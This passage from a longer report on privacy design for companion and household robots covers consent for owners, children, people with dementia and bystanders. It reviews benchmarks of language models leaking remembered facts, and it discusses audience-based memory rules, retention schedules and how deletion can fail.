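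According to Mannheim and colleagues, older people helped to design these robots but had no part in decisions about data, and relatives or carers often supplied the personal information. One interviewee, a company researcher, described a group of older people who at first refused to let any data leave the robot. They agreed after discussing the benefits of sending health data to their doctor, on the condition that they could decide which data went to whom. This is a single anecdote, and the study did not interview older people themselves, but it suggests that a maker can win customers by offering a choice.

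People who need the robot find all-or-nothing terms hardest to refuse. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of parents who accept whatever terms come with a robot because they see it as a necessity for their autistic child. A maker could at least let people decide separately whether the robot stores personal data between sessions and whether it connects to the internet, a distinction Mannheim and colleagues make. Someone who wants the robot to remember them without sharing their data with the company could then allow storage but keep the robot offline.

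### What households ask for and might not use

Li and colleagues brought 36 people from 15 households, aged 3 to 67, to a laboratory furnished like a living room. Each household spent up to two hours with Temi, a wheeled touchscreen robot controlled by a researcher. Participants discussed scenarios such as a robot rolling past while a woman dictates a reminder about a surprise party, and suggested features that would protect their privacy.

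Besides separate profiles, most participants wanted to keep their data on the robot itself, or at least on a server the maker couldn't access. They also wanted to decide how long the robot kept data and to review entries before it stored them permanently. Almost all households asked for physical controls, such as lens covers, off buttons or removable storage, because they did not trust software commands alone.

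Several participants then doubted that they would use these features at home, partly because of the work involved. One complained of having to tell the robot "over and over again" what not to collect, and another did not want to be in charge of the data and said the company could have it. Attachment was another reason. A woman who had named her car thought she would feel bad about turning a robot off, and a man said it would make him sad if the robot couldn't remember small things. Members of the same household also disagreed about which rooms the robot could enter and whether it should keep data for months or years. One couple expected to get so used to the robot that they would no longer notice if it captured their financial documents.

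These were guesses about life with a robot, made after a single laboratory session. If they are right, privacy settings that depend on daily effort will fail in many homes. It would be better for the robot to remember little by default, so that the household has to change the settings only when it wants the robot to remember more.

### The objection that people disclose anyway

A maker might reply that people say they care about privacy but still share personal information with the robot, and research supports this. Mannheim and colleagues describe a "privacy paradox", in which people voice concerns but hand over their data to use a service, and a "robot-privacy paradox", in which the benefits people expect from a social robot override their worries.

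Some people don't mind losing privacy, and they are entitled not to. But we can learn little about people's preferences from their behaviour when the only alternative to sharing everything is to have no robot. A widow who accepts the terms for the sake of company values that company more than the privacy she gives up, but she might still prefer a robot that offered the same company and deleted its recordings. She also hasn't accepted risks that she has never heard of. If the robot draws out her secrets by pretending to share its own, the maker can't fairly cite her openness as proof that she doesn't care about privacy.

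Mannheim and colleagues cite work by Brandimarte and others, who found that people disclosed more when they felt more in control of their privacy. A well-designed settings page could therefore leave Maria more exposed, so it is no substitute for limits on what the company keeps and does. In any case, the objection applies only to people who get something in return for their data, and Paul, who came for lunch, gets nothing.

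### Children and their parents

A parent normally gives legal consent for a young child. *Our business, not the robot's* (Levinson, McKinney and colleagues, 2024) studied how families make such decisions. At a museum workshop, parents and children aged 7 to 11 from six families answered questions about Haru, a prototype tabletop robot, such as whether it should be allowed to remember a girl's favourite cookies or tell her parents that she had eaten an extra one. Parents and children answered first separately, then together.

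The children said yes more often than their parents, and the two agreed on only about half the questions. Their joint answers mostly matched the parents' answers, though this depended on the subject. On questions about a child's bedroom, the joint answer matched the parent's 64% of the time and the child's 20%. On questions about homework, it matched the parent's 38% of the time and the child's 44%.

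Many discussions were about who should be responsible for telling others about a child. One girl decided that if the child in the story wanted people to know her favourite cookies, "she would tell someone herself". A mother told her daughter that "a robot doesn't need to tattle on you". No family would let Haru tell a toy company what a child wanted.

Explaining which sensors Haru used made no significant difference to the answers. This is thin evidence, since it comes from six families responding to imaginary situations, but it should worry anyone who relies on longer notices. Children under 7 couldn't engage meaningfully with the questions, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. One 7-year-old accepted that the robot could take pictures of her face to see whether she was confused, "if it's my personal one". Her mother agreed on the understanding that the pictures wouldn't go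 anywhere else. Sending them to the robot's maker would break the condition on which both had agreed.

A parent's consent also does not protect the child's privacy from the parent. Berzuk and colleagues report that children tell robots secrets they would not share with an adult, and may not realise that the robot can pass those secrets on. In the sessions run by Li and colleagues, one mother raised the idea of sending the robot to her children's rooms to monitor them, and her 11-year-old daughter said she would tell it to turn off. Some parents of older children wanted to be able to review the children's conversations with the robot.

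Researchers who work with children usually ask for the child's own agreement, called assent, as well as the parent's consent. Robot makers could do the same. The parent would decide whether the robot has a memory, and the robot would explain to the child in simple words that it keeps what the child says and that a parent may see it. The child could pause the memory. The maker should also ask again as the child grows, because a parent who agreed to a robot for a 6-year-old may not have thought about what the same child will confide at 13.

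### People with dementia

People with dementia may still be able to give informed consent. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a week-long trial of a robot for conversation exercises in people's homes. With guidance from dementia care managers, the researchers recruited nine people who had enough capacity to consent, and a spouse or partner also consented where applicable. Five of the nine lived alone, so nobody else at home would have noticed if they forgot the robot was recording. The system kept its audio on a small computer in the home, according to *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy* (2026).

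This method excludes people with more advanced dementia, including many care-home residents. Focus groups in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) questioned whether patients in nursing homes can truly consent to data collection. In many countries, a relative cannot sign for them without legal authority, such as a power of attorney that covers the decision. A daughter with that authority is supposed to use it for her father's benefit, but she may also want the record for her own peace of mind.

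Other people's opinions may not match what a person with dementia would accept. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025) reports interviews in which 11 interviewees accepted audio recordings of therapy sessions, while three said it depended on the person. One interviewee reported that families wanted cameras removed from residents' apartments.

Even if the father's consent is valid, he may not be aware of the recording when he speaks. He may agree on Monday, forget by Wednesday and then tell the robot something he would tell only a friend. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a procedure that reduced this problem. Before every session, both the person with dementia and their main carer received consent forms, and the participant then pressed "Start Recording"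 before answering. That works for a scheduled session with trained staff, but a companion robot that listens all day has no session start at which to take these steps.

He may also become unable to use the buttons. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) warns that people's ability to learn new technology declines as dementia progresses. The robot should therefore remember less as he becomes less able to control it, keeping only what his care requires. If he turns it to face the wall, his family should treat that as a refusal, even if his daughter has signed a consent form.

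### Visitors and people in public places

In the study by Li and colleagues, one couple planned to tell visitors that they owned a robot, explain what it could and couldn't do, and let them decide whether to see it. This is a good plan, but few hosts are likely to make that effort for every visitor.

In public places there may be no host to ask. Postnikoff, the security researcher who could not find out which company was responsible for the data from Incheon airport's robots, proposes in the Brookings article that operators put up signs saying what their robots collect. The signs should include a web address or QR code for details. For people who can't use the signs, the robot should have a button that explains its sensors and lets them opt out of data it has already collected. Postnikoff admits that the robot may already have a great deal of information about someone by the time they touch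 the button. A company's logo on the robot is also not enough to identify its operator, since anyone can buy a logo sticker.

Researchers who film robots in public have much the same difficulty. *Walking with Robots* (2026) studied cleaning robots at an airport, where the cameras caught many hundreds of passers-by, and judged it infeasible to ask them all for permission. The team put a sign on the robot and blurred faces in its video extracts. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) also blurred passers-by without asking them. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), a study of mobile trash barrels, asked people for permission after they had interacted with a robot, but did not ask those who only walked past. The researchers recorded spoken agreement because a signed form would have been the only document linking a person to the study.

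Blurring works for these researchers because they don't need to identify anyone. A robot with persistent memory has to recognise returning travellers to treat them differently, so its operator can't rely on blurring. A public robot should forget each person unless they have asked to be remembered.

When people approach a robot in a fixed place, it can ask for their consent first. In *When to Say "Hi"*, Schiffmann, Struth and colleagues (2025) tested a talking robot head at the Deutsches Museum Bonn. A poster explained the data processing, and visitors had to press a red buzzer before entering the marked-off area around the robot. The robot stayed idle until someone pressed the buzzer, and it reminded visitors that it needed their consent. The researchers still collected 201 usable one-person conversations in under four weeks. But a person who presses the buzzer consents only for themselves,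 and a buzzer wouldn't suit a robot that roams an airport.

### Comparing ways of asking

| Method | What it can achieve | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up screen | A record that the owner accepted the terms | Everyone else, and whatever the owner didn't read |
| Spoken notice | Reaches guests and people who can't read a screen | Guests may not feel free to object in front of their host |
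| Light or sound | Shows that a sensor is on | How long the data last and who gets them |
| Guest mode | Can stop the robot storing anything during a visit | Someone has to turn it on |
| Companion app | Lets the account holder view and delete entries | People in the record who have no account |
| Renewed consent | Catches forgetting and changes of mind | People tire of it if it comes too often |

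Fuller notices can make people less comfortable. Mannheim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worried more when they learned about a robot's speech and face recognition than when they learned about its face recognition alone. The added worry may simply mean that people understood what the robot does, so it is not necessarily a reason for sellers to tell them less.

Lights and symbols that show whether a robot is recording are reliable only if its maker is honest. Some participants in the study by Li and colleagues suggested a sleeping face to show that the robot wasn't recording, but Berzuk and colleagues warn about this signal. A shutter over the lens is more reliable because anyone can see that it blocks the view, though the robot also needs a switch that cuts off its microphones.

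A guest mode may protect only the hosts. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) distinguishes the risk that a robot collects information about bystanders from the risk that it reveals its user's information to them. The guest mode that Li and colleagues recommend would stop visitors from seeing the household's data or giving the robot tasks without permission. A guest mode should also stop the robot from storing what visitors say. The robot could switch to this mode when it detects a second voice and announce that its memory is off, so that Paul doesn't have to refuse in front of Maria.

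Companion apps help owners most. Horstmann and colleagues designed one that lets the owner mute the microphone before a phone call and have conversations deleted automatically after a chosen period. In their test with ten students, those who felt more in control of the robot also tended to think the app protected their privacy (a correlation of 0.53). Horstmann and colleagues find this encouraging, but with so few students it could easily be chance. If a daughter holds the account for her father's robot, the app also gives her control over his record unless he has his own access.

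Asking people again for consent is the best remedy for the ignorance that Bell and colleagues found, provided that the robot shows them their actual records. When Maria first switches the robot on, she can't picture what a year of memory will contain. After a month, the robot could show her ten entries about herself, including its guesses, and ask whether she wants it to continue. If she says no, the robot should delete the entries and still remind her to take her medicine. In the households that Li and colleagues studied, some people suggested reviewing their data every night, and others thought once a month was more realistic.

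## Controlling what the robot repeats and to whom

A robot can also harm people by what it says aloud, even if they agreed to everything in its memory. Suppose Maria's robot stores its whole memory on board and reminds her at one o'clock each day to take her antidepressant, as she asked it to. When Paul comes to lunch, it announces the reminder in front of him, and he learns about her depression. On-device processing doesn't prevent this disclosure, because no data left the house.

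### A father asks where his daughter is

*CONFIDANT* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) gives a harder example. A robot called Misty passes Barbara's room and overhears her say on the phone that she will sneak out to a party before her parents get home. That evening her father, Bill, asks Misty whether it has seen her. He thinks she may have stayed late at school.

The table compares the phone call with a full answer from Misty, using the five elements of Nissenbaum's contextual integrity.

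| Element | The phone call | Misty's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Barbara | Misty |
| Recipient | A friend | Her father |
| Subject | Barbara | Barbara |
| Type of information | Her plan for the evening | Her plan for the evening |
| Condition of transfer | She chose to tell a friend | Misty overheard her and didn't ask |

Telling Bill would breach the norms of a phone call between friends, but many families hold that a parent may know where a schoolchild is at night. The five elements show where the two information flows differ without settling which norm should take precedence. Most people would probably want Misty to tell Bill if Barbara were eight, or if it were two in the morning and she wasn't answering her phone. Tang and colleagues note that disclosure might damage Barbara's trust in the robot while improving Bill's relationship with it.

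Misty can tell Bill, "She went out this evening", which lets him know that Barbara isn't at school without revealing her phone conversation. Misty could also say, "I don't pass on what people say on the phone", but only if it gives that answer every time. If it normally chats freely and refuses only tonight, Bill will guess that there is something to hide. Claiming to know nothing would protect Barbara, but it would be a lie to her father.

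The antidepressant reminder is a different problem. The subject, the information and Maria's instructions are the same as on any other day, but the recipients now include Paul, who can hear the robot. The robot shouldn't stay silent, because Maria still needs her tablet.

### Leaving the decision to a language model

The simplest design puts the robot's memories into the prompt and relies on the language model to be discreet. *MuPPET* (2026) tests such an assistant in a group chat, with private memories about one member in its prompt.

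The best-known test of such discretion is *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented ten adults with about 147 facts each, on subjects such as health, money and relationships. A model received all of one person's facts as memories and wrote messages on that person's behalf in about 46 situations, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. On average, a message needed about 7 of the facts, and about 84 would have been inappropriate to include. GPT-5 judged which facts were needed and which were inappropriate by answering as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed.

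The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that the model revealed at least once where it should have withheld them, across five attempts at each message. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
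| Claude-4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A single slip in hundreds of messages is enough to count a fact as revealed, so the 69% for Qwen-3 is not the share of its messages that leaked. Some slips were serious, though. Models gave a divorce case number to a human resources department and told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence.

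GPT-4o leaked the least unnecessary information but also left out the largest share of what was necessary. When told to put privacy first, GPT-5 revealed less unnecessary information but also less necessary information. GPT-5 could usually tell which subject a message was about but was worse at choosing which details about that subject to include. In messages to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones.

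The people in *CIMemories* were fictional, and the messages went to outsiders rather than to relatives at home. GPT-5 helped define what was inappropriate, which may have improved its own score. The scoring also missed hints, because it counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full. *InferPriv* (2026) tested what a curious recipient could infer from an assistant's replies and found that such leaks were far more common than open disclosure. For example, "Perhaps skip the wine tonight, Maria" states no medical information, but a guest could infer a good deal from it. The code for *CIMemories* is public, so a robot maker can run the test on the model it plans to use.

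### Why leaks accumulate

After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld, and after 40 tasks it had revealed 9.6%. The figure reached 25.1% when Mireshghallah and colleagues ran each prompt five times, because the model leaked different facts on different attempts. A robot that behaved well in a demonstration could therefore fail in the same situation a week later.

If p is the chance that a robot reveals a particular fact on one occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it has revealed the fact at least once after n occasions is

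1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose Maria has company twice a week, or 104 times a year, and the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning her depression each time. The chance that it does so within a year is about 10%. If it stores twenty such facts, each equally likely to come up, the chance that it reveals at least one within a year is 88%.

Leaks accumulated almost exactly as this formula predicts in *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on 986 sequences of about six office and family tasks using email, calendars and notes. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 89.5% of individual tasks without a leak. If leaks were independent, about 51% of its six-task sequences would be free of them, and 52.9% were. The weakest of the six models, Kimi K2, leaked in 87% of sequences. Between 86% and 92% of leaks happened in tasks that the agent otherwise completed successfully,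 so a user would have had little reason to look for them.

In a home, p may also rise over time because the robot keeps learning. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more inappropriate facts to GPT-5's memory while keeping the number of necessary facts the same, violations rose steadily and completeness did not improve. A robot might also misapply preferences. For example, if it has learned that Maria enjoys rude jokes, it might tell one to her priest. *BenchPreS* found that models that follow remembered preferences most faithfully also apply them more often where they don't belong.

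### Tests set in homes

For *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 scenes in which a household robot witnesses something private. In one, the robot enters a bedroom where a father is singing along to a children's film with his seven-year-old daughter. The researchers asked 450 people what the robot should do next, then put the same questions to ten models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3.

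On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot should announce that it has collected data, most models agreed with people about 87% of the time. But six of the ten models chose the more private option every time, so their score only shows how often people chose it too. On questions with more options, such as how long to keep the data and whom to tell, agreement fell to between 36% and 53%. It rose to between 57% and 64% when the researchers told the models about a person's attitudes to privacy and showed them how that person had answered for another scene, but Grok 3, the best model overall, often just copied the example.

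In every scene, people most often wanted the robot to share data only with those to whom it was directly relevant. It would be hard to build a robot on that principle alone, because Bill would say that his daughter's location was directly relevant to him.

*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) presents EAPrivacy, a benchmark of more than 400 text scenarios that tests, among other things, whether models notice a change in the social situation. When circumstances changed, for instance when people were meeting in a room the robot was supposed to clean, the best of 16 model variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the most suitable action 59% of the time. When a task came with a privacy request, models put the task ahead of the request in up to 86% of cases.

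The ImmersedPrivacy benchmark in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated rooms, pictures and sound instead of text. None of the 12 models tested chose the best action more than 65% of the time when the social situation changed. When delivering water to a resident, nine out of ten models chose to speak even if the resident was on the phone. In another scenario, someone hides pill bottles, saying they don't want the children to ask about them, and someone else later tells the robot to move everything on the desk to a public cabinet. In cases like this, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the whole task and protected the secret 51% of the time. Most other models did so less than 20% of the time, and choosing at random would have succeeded 14% of the time.

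When Wang and colleagues replaced the sound with written descriptions, the results hardly changed, so better microphones would not have helped. The models' mistakes were mostly in judgement. Both benchmarks mainly concern handling objects and entering rooms, so they are indirect evidence of what a robot would say.

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on information about several people at once, such as group photographs and shared calendars. Six recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to more than one person. But seven scored below 74% at naming the other people affected, as Paul is when Maria talks about him. Five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate. The correct answer to that question was no every time, so a model that always said no would have scored 100%.

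*GateMem* (2026) is the closest match to a shared home robot, with about ten members and associates of a household using one assistant. The software gives the model the asker's identity and the access rules, so the model doesn't have to recognise anyone. Even with the full history in the prompt, GPT-5.4 failed 16.8% of the household tests that required it to withhold something, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 17.9%.

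None of these tests covers the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026, which may well do better. GPT-4 revealed secrets in 39% of cases in a 2023 test, and Shen and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini models can now complete that test without a leak. But the 2023 test used short written scenarios with a single secret, and models from 2026 still fail when there are more facts and more people. A maker should not rely on the model alone to keep secrets until it has tested its own robot over many simulated visits.

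### Filtering memories before the model sees them

A model cannot repeat a memory that isn't in its prompt, so many designs restrict what the software retrieves. The most obvious method is to give each person a separate memory. *AIM* (Hasan and Vesal, 2026) proposes a multi-user system that manages private and shared memories separately, so that everyone can still benefit from useful general knowledge.

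Keeping a separate memory for each person would stop Elena from learning what Maria said by asking the robot, but it would not have prevented the reminder at lunch, because the robot was speaking to Maria from Maria's own memory while Paul listened. Separate memories also don't stop the robot from bringing information from one area of a person's life into a conversation about another. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, PersistBench, in which models had a median failure rate of 53% on this problem.

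Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, suggests a rule based on audiences instead. The software labels each memory with everyone who was present when it was recorded. Later, it adds the memory to the prompt only if everyone now present was in that original audience. In symbols, a memory F may enter a conversation C only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(F),

where V(C) is the set of people present now and Aud(F) is the set of people who were present then.

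If Maria tells the robot about her hospital appointment when they are alone, the audience is Maria. The robot can bring it up when she is next alone, but not when Elena is in the room. If Paul mentions his illness to Maria over lunch, the audience is Maria and Paul. The robot may remind Maria about it afterwards, but it may not tell her brother. Barbara was the only person within Misty's hearing when she made her call, so Misty could not tell Bill. If the software can't identify who is present, it uses only memories marked as public.

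In Liu's tests, no forbidden memory reached the prompt in any of 79 invented scenarios. Liu points out that this follows from the design, since the rule is a simple membership check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The tests confirm that the software followed the rule, but they provide little evidence of how useful a robot would be under it.

The design also needs changes before it would suit a home. Liu designed it for a personal assistant with one owner, who belongs to every audience and can see everything. If a daughter holds the account for her father's robot, she could see whatever he tells it in private. A maker should apply the rule to the owner as it does to anyone else. It should also be careful with summaries, because an entry such as "Maria has had a difficult year" may combine things she said in front of different people, and the software can't check it fact by fact.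 Liu's system withholds such summaries from everyone but the owner.

Some makers may prefer to check the robot's reply just before it speaks. Liu objects that the model has already read the private fact by then. This matters less in a kitchen than in a system of many connected agents, because Paul hears only the final sentence. But a filter that looks for the word "antidepressant" won't catch the remark about the wine, so checking replies should only be a backup.

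### Finding out who can hear

Liu assumes that the system can identify the participants, as a group chat can from its member list. A robot in a kitchen has to identify them using its sensors. It may miss someone standing in the hallway, or a false match could make it count Elena as present when she isn't.

In the November 2026 tutoring study *For You, Not for Everyone*, a robot checked whether its student was alone without identifying any visitors. It first stored 50 samples of the student's face and posture, then turned its head about 45 degrees to each side. It counted a visitor as present only after detecting them in three consecutive frames. It processed the images locally and deleted the student's samples after the lesson. This kind of sweep can still miss a person behind the robot or in the next room, so a robot should also listen for other voices and let its owner tell it "I have company".

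### Predicting what people would keep private

Confidant, the privacy controller that Tang and colleagues built for social robots, is designed to infer from context whether a conversation was private. It uses the speakers' relationship, their mood, the topic, the level of detail, the place, the number of listeners and any phrases such as "Don't tell anyone this". Its rules are based on the answers of 174 people who read conversations and judged whether they were sensitive. Software turned patterns in those answers into if-then rules that assign each conversation a low, moderate or high level of control.

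A second group of 95 people rated a robot that used Confidant higher on privacy awareness, social awareness and trustworthiness than one with no privacy controls. This is encouraging, but they did not compare Confidant with other privacy controls.

Confidant also depends on speech recognition and topic classification, and an error in either could lead it to treat a secret as safe to repeat. On standard tests, its speech recognition got about 13% of words wrong, and its topic classifier was right only 65% of the time, partly because the test used different topic labels. Its most useful feature for a product may be its simplest, recognising an explicit request for secrecy. A robot should treat "don't tell anyone" as a fixed rule. But people who have forgotten that a robot is listening rarely make such a request, so its absence doesn't show that they are happy for the robot to repeat what they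 said.

### Asking first

When a robot is unsure whether it may repeat something, it can ask the person concerned. It has to ask in private, because "May I tell Elena about your hospital appointment?" reveals the appointment if Elena is in the room.

Controlling what a model shares can take a lot of work. Staab and colleagues built PrivacyFlow, a system that makes the model list each piece of information it plans to share, work out what the recipient could infer, and then proceed, refuse or ask the user before it acts. This reduced leaks per task by 53% to 80% across six models. Only adding an instruction to protect privacy changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points in the three models tested, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse with the instruction.

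How often the system asked the user depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in 3% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25% and GPT-5.4 in 89%. GPT-5.4 did very well if approved requests count as protecting privacy, but only because it asked about almost everything. A real owner would get tired of the questions, but the user in these tasks was a language model that approved most plans. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the extra reasoning made tasks take about 3.9 times as long, which matters little for an email but would leave an awkward silence in a conversation.

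A home robot could ask once, when it stores a memory, who else may hear it. After Maria mentions the appointment, it might say, "Is that just between us?" Her answer sets the audience for that memory, so the robot doesn't need to ask again whenever someone visits. This would also make Liu's rule less overcautious. If Maria is happy for her daughter to know, the robot can add the daughter to the audience even though she wasn't there for the conversation.

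### Giving sensitive information privately

In the tutoring study, 40 adults took a Japanese lesson from a robot head with a screen on its chest. Partway through, a member of the research team came in and sat about two metres away. The robot then criticised each participant's pronunciation and handwriting with scripted insults, however well they had done. For half of the participants, it spoke the criticism aloud. For the other half, it looked around, turned its body and screen away from the visitor, asked for the participant's attention and showed the same words on the screen.

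On a seven-point scale, participants rated the discreet robot at 5.84 for privacy awareness, against 3.36 for the other robot. They also found it more socially competent (4.85 against 3.53). Average embarrassment was lower with the discreet robot (2.75 against 3.85), but the difference could be due to chance. Some participants minded the rudeness itself, and one thought the visitor could see anyway how badly they were doing.

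The study measured impressions of privacy rather than privacy itself. The researchers didn't check whether the visitor could read the screen, so a robot that turned away without hiding anything might have received similar ratings. They also assigned participants to the groups alternately rather than at random. Only 12 of the 20 people with the discreet robot thought it had noticed the visitor. One said it turned "for no reason", so makers may need to explain the behaviour to owners in advance.

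The same method would solve the problem at Maria's lunch. The robot could say "Maria, I have a message for you" and show the reminder on a screen that faces her, or send it to her phone. If she doesn't respond, it could repeat the neutral sentence a few minutes later. But this works only if she can read the screen and remember what the sentence means. For someone with poor sight or dementia, a carer may have to choose between a spoken reminder that guests can hear and a higher risk of a missed dose. The person receiving the reminders should make that choice in advance if they can.

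### When the robot says too little

A robot that never mentioned anything personal would leak nothing, but it would be useless as a companion. *GateMem* measures both how well a system answers authorised people and how often it fails to withhold information. In its household tests, GPT-5.4 gave authorised people a complete, correct answer 73.4% of the time when it had the full history. When the software instead retrieved only selected memories, taking account of who was asking and the access rules, correct answers fell to 39.1%, while failures to withhold information fell only from 16.8% to 14.7%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correct answers fell from 85.3% to 41.3%, and failures to withhold information rose slightly.

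Ordinary retrieval without the access rules also lowered GPT-5.4's score, to 51.1%, so much of the loss came from retrieval itself. Still, the comparison shows that a maker can't assume that making a robot less useful will make it more private. If a father asks where his glasses are and the robot says it can't discuss that, the refusal deprives him of a useful answer without benefiting anyone.

Withholding information can also be dangerous. A robot with a strict audience rule would tell nobody if a child described being hurt by a relative, and it would withhold a man's allergies from a paramedic. EAPrivacy includes emergencies in which safety should override privacy, such as a cry for help from a neighbouring flat. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku made the wrong choice more than 15% of the time.

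Families can agree on some of these exceptions in advance. The robot might always pass on signs of immediate danger, answer a parent's question about whether a child is at home, and otherwise keep conversations to the people who were in them. Barbara and Bill should both hear these rules, so that she knows what the robot will do before she talks near it. The robot's maker can then test it on pairs of similar questions, one it should answer and one it should not, and report both results.

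Outside emergencies, a home robot should lean towards silence on subjects such as health, money and relationships. Maria can't make Paul forget about her depression once the robot has told him, whereas she needs only a few seconds to tell an overly discreet robot to speak freely.

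## Setting retention periods and making deletion work

Even a robot that is careful about what it reveals should not keep everything forever, so its maker has to decide when to delete what it stores. European law requires a limit but does not set a number of days, so the company has to choose the retention periods and justify them. Companies record these decisions in a retention schedule, which lists each kind of data, how long they keep it and why.

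### Writing the schedule

A retention period is easiest to defend if it ends when the data stop being useful. For their test, In and colleagues invented Alice's cooking project and Bob's honeymoon, and gave each memory a lifespan of this kind. A stable preference had to last until the person changed it, and a decision about a project until the project ended. With this approach, a robot would remember Bob's nut allergy for as long as he has it, but could delete his list of hotels when he comes home.

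The schedule below applies the same idea to a companion robot in a private home. The periods are examples, and a maker should replace them with ones that fit what its own robot does.

| Layer | Illustrative period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw audio and video | Until the robot has replied | No later function needs them |
| Transcripts | 7 days | The owner can check a new memory against what they actually said |
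| Episodic memories | Until the robot has followed up, and 90 days at most | "How did the appointment go?" is useful once |
| Profile facts | Until the person changes them, with a check once a year | Names and allergies stay useful, but tastes change |
| Inferences | 30 days, unless the person confirms them | An unconfirmed guess becomes less reliable with age |
| Biometric templates | Until the person withdraws, or 6 months after the robot last recognised them | Someone who has moved out doesn't need recognition |
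| Maps | Until the household moves or the robot changes hands | The robot needs only the current floor plan |
| Backups | 30 days | Engineers should notice a failure within that time |
| Training data | None without separate consent, then 6 months | Enough time to train and test one model |

The retention period should start when the robot stores an entry. If every retrieval restarted it, the memories a robot mentions most would never expire. Kim's scoring formula already gives higher scores to memories that the system has often retrieved, and a maker that used retrieval in the same way to decide what to delete would keep everything Maria said on the night her husband died. The fact that she is a widow belongs in her profile, where it can remain after the conversation is deleted.

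### How much a time limit removes

Suppose Maria and her robot exchange 40 conversation turns a day. If the robot never deletes anything, the number it holds after three years is

40 × 365 × 3 = 43,800.

With a retention limit, the robot holds only the most recent turns, so the total stops growing at 40 turns for each day of the limit. Backups raise that total, because a turn that the robot deletes after 7 days is still in that day's backup. The maker keeps the backup for another 30 days, so turns remain recoverable for 37 days.

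| Limit on turns | Turns on the robot after three years | Turns recoverable with 30-day backups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43,800 | 43,800 |
| 90 days | 3,600 | 4,800 |
| 7 days | 280 | 1,480 |

Even the last column understates what remains if the robot keeps the summaries and inferences it made from those turns. In *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a language model writing memories from 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 summaries and facts, about one for every three turns. At that rate, three years with Maria would yield about 15,000. A maker could truthfully advertise that its robot deletes conversations after a week while the robot still held 280 turns and about 15,000 statements drawn from older ones. Those statements are also easier to search than the transcripts.

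### One request to forget

Suppose Elena now has her own robot, and it keeps everything. Over several evenings in March, she tells it about her divorce. In May she says, "Forget what I said about my divorce."

The software first has to treat Elena's request as an instruction. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the simplest memory systems store such a request like any other remark, so the database would now also record that Elena wants to forget her divorce. The software must then find every relevant entry, including those where she mentioned "the lawyer" or "the flat" without the word "divorce".

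Deleting the text of those entries is easy, but a careless implementation leaves copies. Many databases mark a deleted row as free space without overwriting it. When Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in a memory and deleted them in the ordinary way, all 35 were still in the raw files. They also found that the delete function in one version of mem0, a widely used memory component, writes the old text into a history table.

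Deleting the embeddings is also easy, but the designer has to remember to do it, because someone who obtains an embedding can recover much of the text it represents. Some search indexes only hide embeddings that are marked as deleted. In the same test, Ameur and colleagues restored these hidden embeddings and used them to pick the true secret from 100 candidates in 26 of 35 cases.

Deleted information can survive in summaries. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that deleting only the original record left as much of it in the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from the remaining material, deleting the summary, and replacing the passage with a note that something had been removed all worked equally well. The hard part is therefore knowing which summaries to treat, and for that the software must have recorded what each one was made from.

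Inferred traits are harder still to delete. In April the robot may have concluded that Elena is anxious about money. That entry doesn't mention the divorce, and it may also draw on a conversation about her car. If the divorce was the only evidence, the software should delete the entry. If there was other evidence, it can delete the entry and work out the trait again from what is left, provided the robot has a reason to hold the trait at all.

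Engineers rarely edit backups, so the practical way to remove deleted entries from them is to let the backups expire. The maker also needs a list of deleted entries, by number and without their content, so that it can delete them again if it restores a backup. Otherwise a deleted entry, such as one about a user's divorce, could reappear after a server failure.

Once a maker has trained a model on Elena's conversations, removing the divorce from it is usually impractical. *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (2024), a survey, describes retraining as resource-intensive, and researchers are still looking for methods that need fewer resources. A maker can avoid the problem by not training on home conversations.

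### Encryption that follows the summaries

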